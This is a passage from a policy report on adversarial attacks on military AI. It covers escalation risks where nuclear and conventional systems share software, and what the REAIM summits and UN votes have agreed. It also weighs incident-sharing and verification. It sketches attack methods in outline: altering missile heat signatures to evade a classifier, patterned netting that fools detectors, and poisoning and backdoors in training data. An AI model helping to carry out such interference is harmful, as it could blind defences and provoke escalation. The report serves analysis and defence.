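Kunertova accepts that losing a real-time picture in a crisis makes it harder to know what happened and who did it, which raises the chance of inadvertent escalation. Allies who wanted to agree their responses in advance would first have to settle whether poisoning an adversary's data counts as an offensive cyber operation, a question Kunertova leaves open. Kunertova argues that NATO should expect an attacker to plead "accident" or "loss of control" and should not move its red lines because of such excuses. This would stop an aggressor from avoiding a response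 by blaming its software, but it would also mean treating a genuine malfunction on the other side as an attack.

The study's future scenarios come from two questions, whether AI gives armies a real advantage and whether it makes their rivals feel more threatened.

| | Rivals feel no more threatened | Rivals feel more threatened |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives a real advantage | Guarded opportunism | Brave new world |
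| AI gives no decisive advantage | AI fatigue | Minority report |

In guarded opportunism, the scenario Kunertova finds most plausible, Russia keeps cutting cables and breaking into data centres, but NATO quickly finds out who is responsible and recovers. AI fatigue, the least likely scenario, serves mainly as a baseline.

In "brave new world," NATO's AI works so well that Russia looks for ways to destroy it on a large scale. Governments begin to treat a nuclear electromagnetic pulse as a kind of electronic warfare, some resume nuclear tests, and autonomous systems may fight "flash wars" too quickly for people to intervene. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine makes this scenario somewhat more plausible, since it lists large aerospace attacks, explicitly including drones, among the conditions for nuclear use.

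The Minority report scenario matters most for interference. In it, AI brings no decisive advantage, but leaders believe exaggerated claims about it, and nuclear powers start to see routine exercises as cover for a surprise attack at machine speed. They also see an opponent's better surveillance as a threat to their own nuclear forces. All of this can happen without anyone breaking a model. The scenario resembles RAND Europe's point that perceived vulnerability is enough to do harm, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that only effects on the ground drive escalation, because here beliefs drive it.

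### Shared conventional and nuclear systems

The fear of escalation is most specific where conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. Schneider (2026), writing about cyber operations and nuclear stability, cites the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, who argued in 2018 that this entanglement could lead to an unintended nuclear war. Satellites that warn of nuclear missiles also detect conventional ones, and some communications satellites carry both kinds of orders, so an enemy fighting a conventional war has ordinary reasons to attack them. The victim may mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike, as RAND Europe warns, or may fear that it will soon be unable to use its own nuclear weapons.

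An attack on a model could set off the same reaction. Suppose software classifies missile launches from satellite data and sends its output to both an air-defence headquarters and the nuclear command. An enemy who wants to hit air bases with 20 conventional missiles alters their heat signature so that the software ignores them. The nuclear command's warning system now overlooks missiles too. If the command's officers discover this during the raid, they can't tell whether the enemy wanted to protect the conventional missiles or to hide a nuclear salvo.

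An attacker might not know that a country's nuclear command uses the software it is interfering with, because militaries keep such connections secret. Officers who discovered that a model had been deceived would have to work out how long it had been wrong and what else it had missed, whereas the owner of a destroyed satellite knows what has been lost.

The risk that such interference will widen a conflict depends on whether the victim can safely wait before responding. RAND's companion study on command systems warns that a state unsure whether its command and its means of retaliation would survive may be tempted to strike first. Horowitz argues that AI's effect on stability depends mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The more confidence states have in that capability, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine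 speed. A country with a few dozen missiles in known silos may think it has only minutes to act if its warning software fails, whereas one with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait.

Governments can reduce the danger by giving nuclear command its own sensors and models, and by keeping AI out of the decision to launch, an issue the United Nations has voted on. But separate systems cost more, and a state may even prefer to use the same ones for its nuclear and conventional forces, hoping that fear of nuclear war will deter an enemy from attacking them.

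### The missing evidence

No government is publicly known to have suspected an attack on its AI during a crisis and had to decide what to do. The cases of the Chinese ship *Yinhe* and the Cold War alarms all involved mistakes that people found before any shooting started. Mistakes that nobody caught in time might look quite different.

Nobody outside the armed forces knows how often military AI fails by itself. The 0.1 in the calculation is an invented figure, and raising it to 0.4 changed the result from a probable attack to even odds. Armies could measure the rate fairly cheaply by logging every failure during exercises, including exercises with jamming and unfamiliar vehicles. A staff with such records would at least know how many failures to expect in a bad week when nobody has attacked the AI.

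None of the games described above gave teams identical damage while varying whether a fault, an attack or an unknown cause had produced it, but a simple experiment could. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructure* describes a game that comes close to this design. Players considered 33 cyber attacks on 14 sectors, with effects ranging from purely virtual to nuclear. The attacks came first from a state and, on the second day, from a non-state group. If players in a similar game about AI responded in the same way whatever the cause, the argument from effects would be much stronger. If an unknown cause made them escalate more than a known attack did, RAND's researchers would have the better case.

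Who plays also matters, because most of the available results come from Americans and their allies, while a Chinese or Russian commander might make the decision in a real crisis. RAND's companion study notes that centralised governments may value tightly controlled, automated decision-making more than democracies do, and that the two may misread each other as a result. There is little evidence even on American forces. Resnick Samotin (2026), who studied over-reliance on AI advice in a survey experiment, describes the existing evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited.

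## What the summits and the United Nations have agreed

Since 2023, governments have discussed military AI mainly at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and at the United Nations. Nearly everything they have agreed concerns how an army should use its own AI. They have agreed much less about protecting that AI from attack, and no government has promised in any of the agreed texts not to attack another country's models.

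### The Hague, 2023

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. According to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), about 2,000 delegates came from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. They produced a 25-paragraph Call to Action that is not legally binding.

None of the 25 paragraphs in the Call to Action from REAIM (2023) mentions hostile interference. The signatories worry about the "potential unreliability of AI systems", bias in data, and armies that adopt AI before testing it properly. They want controls on data quality from the earliest stage of design, and they want states to exchange lessons about reducing risk. These measures would also hinder an attacker, since training data is harder to poison if an army checks it, but a ministry could follow them all without looking for attempts to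 make its models fail.

Fifty-seven states agreed to the modest text, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, according to *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, put the number above 60. China signed but recommended working through the United Nations.

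The United States signed too, and used the summit to present its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It revised the text that November, and by the end of 2024 more than 50 states had endorsed it, though China and Russia had not. Endorsing states agree to test military AI rigorously throughout its life, to let their own staff audit the data and methods behind it, and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Switching a system off helps whether a fault or an enemy caused the behaviour, but only if the operator notices it. The declaration mentions security only as one of the things to test for, and does not mention particular attacks.

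### Seoul, 2024

In September 2024, 96 countries sent representatives to the second summit, in Seoul, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. Sixty-one countries, including the United States, endorsed the resulting Blueprint for Action, while about 30, including China, did not.

The REAIM Blueprint (2024) mentions people with bad intentions, but mostly those who would use AI as a weapon. It lists "potential misuse or malicious use of the technology" among the sources of risk, and calls for security measures to stop irresponsible actors from acquiring harmful military AI. Both passages concern attackers whose own AI works as intended, not attackers who make another army's AI fail.

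The closest the signatories came to addressing attacks on military AI was "enhanced cyber security", one of nine kinds of measure, from testing protocols to training programmes, that they promised to discuss further. They also wanted safeguards against "malfunctions or unintended consequences". Read generously, that phrase could cover evasion and poisoning, since an enemy can cause a malfunction. However, safeguards against accidents are a poor guide to what would stop an opponent who studies them.

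### A Coruña, 2026

Delegates first dealt directly with attacks on military AI at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. In paragraph 11 of the *Pathways to Action*, the document REAIM issued there, they called it "critical to consider" the risk of cyber threats and of "adversarial manipulation of data, models and outputs".

Under that paragraph, states should recognise that military AI raises problems of reliability, security and resilience, and should deal with these by improving AI assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system does what its owner believes it does. They should consider manipulation as one possible risk and expect AI to advance faster than the methods for checking it. A defence ministry could satisfy all of this by adding a line to its list of risks. The phrase "data, models and outputs" covers poisoning and backdoors fairly clearly.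 It covers evasion less well, because an evasion attack alters an input, though a lenient reader could count inputs as data.

The signatories use firmer language in paragraph 17, where they urge states to strengthen protections for the integrity, availability and confidentiality of data, and to reduce the risk of "data compromise, poisoning or other manipulation", including by terrorist groups. Security engineers use these terms to mean that data is unaltered, there when needed, and secret. The signatories therefore treated poisoning much as Kunertova does, as a security problem that each country should solve for itself.

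Other paragraphs could help a government find out why a system failed. The signatories recommend audit trails, incident reporting, digital forensics and reviews after operations, mainly so that investigators can establish which officer or official was responsible. The same records would help to trace a foreign attacker. If a drone unit keeps the raw video from a failed mission, for instance, its engineers can check whether the vehicles the drones missed carried an unusual pattern.

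The incident reporting happens within each country, however. Between countries, the signatories recommend only voluntary steps. These include sharing policies and methods of legal review, holding joint exercises, visiting each other's research centres where national security allows, and "considering crisis-communication arrangements" to prevent unintended escalation. This last step is the closest any summit has come to the channels RAND Europe wants, but the signatories did not link it to suspected tampering.

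The document places no limits on attacks against military AI beyond those in existing international law. A government could endorse it and still plant false labels in a rival's training data.

### Why support fell

Of the 85 states that attended the A Coruña summit, 35 had endorsed the *Pathways to Action* by its close. Three weeks later the number was 40, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. The list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since reached 45, about a quarter fewer than endorsed the Seoul text. It includes three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan) and Ukraine, but not Poland or the three Baltic states. A state missing from the list may only be slow to sign, since ten signed after the summit ended.

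Neither the United States nor China endorsed the text. The United States had endorsed both earlier documents, and China only the 2023 one. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) reports that no state officially explained its decision, and connects the absences with the summit's move from broad principles to specific measures. RSIS adds that the summit took place later than planned, while Washington's relations with both Beijing and Europe were worsening.

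The more specific text may explain the American decision, but not why China had already rejected the vaguer Seoul document. The paragraphs on manipulation and poisoning probably deterred no country, because under them armies would protect their own systems, which the National Security Agency already advises American operators to do.

### The Global Commission's recommendations

At the 2023 summit the Dutch government announced the Global Commission on REAIM, a group of experts who would propose how to govern military AI. Its report, *Responsible by Design*, came out in September 2025 with five core recommendations. RSIS found that the *Pathways to Action* included two of them. One is that states should base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and the other is that national policies should keep humans responsible throughout a system's life.

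The summit left out the commission's other three proposals: a legally binding agreement that humans will keep control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue between states, and a central network of experts to spread knowledge. RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states did not want conditions on their arsenals, and that other states were wary of paying for new institutions.

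The dialogue mechanism and the expert network are probably the greater loss for a government that suspects interference. A permanent forum would let officials ask about a strange failure without calling a meeting during a crisis, which might itself look like an accusation. An expert network could help a country with few engineers judge whether a failure was odd enough to investigate.

### Votes at the United Nations

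Unlike the summits, the UN General Assembly includes all 193 UN member states. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on draft resolutions each autumn, and the full Assembly usually adopts them in December. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes show governments' positions.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 (First Committee vote) | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
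| Military AI, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The 2024 figures come from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, and the 2025 figures come from its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

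The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started the REAIM summits, sponsored the UN General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. The Assembly adopted the first, resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), on 24 December 2024. Member states affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and encouraged one another to address its risks, including arms races and miscalculation. In June 2025, the UN Secretary-General published a summary of governments' views, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025).

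The second, resolution 80/58, passed on 1 December 2025 and convened three days of informal talks in Geneva. The main change was that the United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, opposed this one. India voted in favour but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanations of Vote*, 2025).

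On the same day, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including any parts that use AI. According to RSIS, none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Six voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Britain, France and the United States had already stated in 2022 that humans would control decisions to launch nuclear missiles, and the United States endorsed similar wording in Seoul. These votes don't show that the nuclear powers want machines to make those decisions. The Assembly's demand was broader, covering the whole chain of sensors, software and communications, where governments may want more automation. The nuclear powers may also have disliked taking instructions on the subject from states without nuclear weapons.

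Human control alone would not protect nuclear command from interference. A president who has to approve every launch still depends on warning software, and an attacker who made that software give wrong information could mislead the president. The resolution would help only if the people in control could check the warning, as American officers did in 1979 by consulting their radars directly.

### Geneva and the 2026 Assembly

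The Geneva talks of 15 to 17 June 2026 were the first meeting on military AI under UN auspices. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend. Many participants feared that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement, and that errors and malfunctions would cause civilian deaths or unintended escalation. Klare does not list attacks on the AI systems themselves among the main worries, although 35 states had said four months earlier that it was critical to consider them.

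The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and participants agreed only that further talks would be useful. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, was to send a factual summary to the First Committee in the autumn.

South Korea and the Netherlands then reintroduced their resolution, and the UN adopted it for a third year running, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The announcement lists "structured dialogue" among its subjects. If that becomes a regular meeting with an agenda, it would be a step towards the permanent mechanism that the Global Commission wanted.

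The United States has chosen to stay out of this process. During the October debate, it argued that the UN is the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", the current administration's word for AI in general, according to *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* on the Senegalese news site PressAfrik. Supporters of regulation plan to meet at a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

PressAfrik also describes separate talks on cyber security in the same committee, which could cover some attacks on AI. UN members have recognised voluntary rules for behaviour in cyberspace since 2015. Under one of these, states should prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions" in technology products, which would include a backdoor in a vehicle detector. Russia wants a binding treaty on cyber security but rejects binding rules on military AI. Its cyber proposal emphasises national sovereignty,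 and Ukraine accused it of trying to control or paralyse the talks. Attacks on AI models could easily go unaddressed, because the diplomats in each set of talks might reasonably expect those in the other to deal with them.

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, is trying to bring the work together. It planned to launch a forum on military AI in October 2026 as part of a new centre, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). The institute's director, Robin Geiss, said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all helped fund the centre, but was vague about what the forum would do. The institute is also developing voluntary guidelines for the industry, which it presented in A Coruña with the UN human rights office (UNIDIR, 2026). The guidelines could matter for interference because companies train many of the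 models that armies use and may be the only ones able to check the training data.

### The decision on autonomous weapons

Another negotiation, about how much human control autonomous weapons need when they select and attack targets, gets far more attention. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. They left open whether it would be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, but the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

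A strict accord could reduce some opportunities for attack. If it required a person to look at the video before every strike, a painted pattern that fools only software would be less useful. But poisoned intelligence could still mislead that person, and the accord would not protect the models that plan campaigns or summarise reports.

### Whether to share incidents or hide them

Governments that want to cooperate against interference disagree about how much to disclose. RAND Europe proposes that allies share incidents and techniques, and that rivals have a way to ask each other about suspected attacks. Irma Arguello, who spoke at the Geneva talks, made a similar case for developing countries in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, a policy brief that recommends auditable systems and agreed ways to communicate incidents. The brief also warns that a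 country that buys AI from a foreign supplier can become dependent on that supplier. Such a country may be unable to investigate a failure unless the supplier discloses information.

Governments rarely argue openly against sharing, but their reluctance shows in qualifications such as "where consistent with national security", which the signatories in A Coruña attached to both the sharing of policies and the visits. They have good reason to be reluctant. An army that prints a pattern on its netting usually can't tell whether the pattern works, because it sees only that some drones flew past. If the other side reports that its detector missed 12 lorries under patterned netting, the army learns that the pattern works. Governments that hope to exploit such weaknesses in their rivals' AI have a further reason to keep techniques secret.

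A rough calculation shows how quickly the danger grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each ally that receives a report has a 2 per cent chance of letting it reach the enemy. If r allies receive it, the chance of a leak is

1 − 0.98ʳ

Sharing a report with more allies would protect more of them but would also make a leak more likely. The chance of a leak is about 6 per cent with three allies and about 47 per cent with the 31 other members of NATO.

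Software companies reduce this danger by fixing a flaw before they publish the details. An army could likewise retrain its detector before warning its allies, but the allies would remain exposed during the retraining, and some attacks, such as backdoors, have no complete fix.

A count of unexplained failures reveals much less than a description of the method that caused one. In a crisis, governments most need counts, because they have to judge whether a cluster of failures is unusual. Suppose an air force records five clusters in a year. Chance alone could easily have made it three or seven, so the air force's estimate of the normal rate has an error of about 45 per cent (√5 divided by 5). If 20 allied air forces with similar equipment pool their records and find 100 clusters, the error falls to 10 per cent. They should still leave out the circumstances of each failure, because a list of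 the weather and vehicles that confuse a detector would help an enemy evade it.

Pooling failure counts among allies therefore looks worthwhile even to a government that guards its techniques closely. Sharing the techniques themselves makes most sense within a small group that uses the same model, since those allies would benefit most from a warning and be harmed most by a leak. Rivals need only a way to report that something has gone wrong and to ask questions. ETV Bharat mentions a September 2026 proposal for such an alert system between the United States and China, covering AI problems that could threaten national security.

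### What a verifiable commitment would need

Other states could verify a promise not to attack AI only if it clearly stated what it forbade. A ban on methods would be hard to define because the law of war permits decoys and camouflage, and nobody could reliably tell a decoy meant for a pilot from one meant for a detector. A ban on interfering with particular targets would be clearer. States could agree not to tamper with any model used in nuclear command, as Black and colleagues suggested, or with public datasets that hospitals and other civilian users share.

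If an agreement put some systems off limits, attackers would have to know which ones, but a dishonest signatory could use a list of protected models to find targets. States could instead keep nuclear warning software separate from everything else and announce only that they had done so.

Inspection would be harder still. Under the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side let the other's inspectors visit its bases and count its missiles to check that it was keeping its promises. Evidence of poisoning or a backdoor lies inside the victim's model, so the victim would have to open its systems to foreign inspectors, while the suspect's preparations might fit on one laptop. A government that had just found a weakness in its air defences would be very reluctant to let them in.

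Available backdoor detectors also flag some clean models, so using them would lead to false accusations. Even when a detection is correct, it is rarely possible to tell from the backdoor who planted it.

Tamper-evident records could solve part of the problem. Each night, an air-defence unit could calculate a cryptographic hash of that day's logs and sensor recordings and send only the hash, which reveals nothing useful about the contents, to a neutral body. If the unit later claimed that an attack had blinded it on a certain day, it could show investigators that day's records, and they could check them against the hash. A match would prove that nobody had changed the records after the unit sent the hash, but not that the unit had recorded everything honestly beforehand.

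Somebody would have to judge those records. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends samples from a suspected attack to at least two laboratories, so that no single government's scientists decide the result. A similar body for AI could give the same records to two teams of engineers in different countries and publish only their conclusion. However, engineers have no method for telling a clever attack from an ordinary failure that is as dependable as the well-tested methods chemists use to look for known substances.

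States could more easily verify promises about procedure. They might promise to answer a question about a suspected attack within 24 hours, to keep raw sensor data for 90 days after any serious failure, and to test the line between their headquarters every month. A missed answer would be obvious, and a monthly test would show whether the line worked, without anyone examining a model. Such promises would not prevent an attack. A guilty government could answer on time and lie, but its answer would be on record, and investigators might later be able to check it against the deposited logs.
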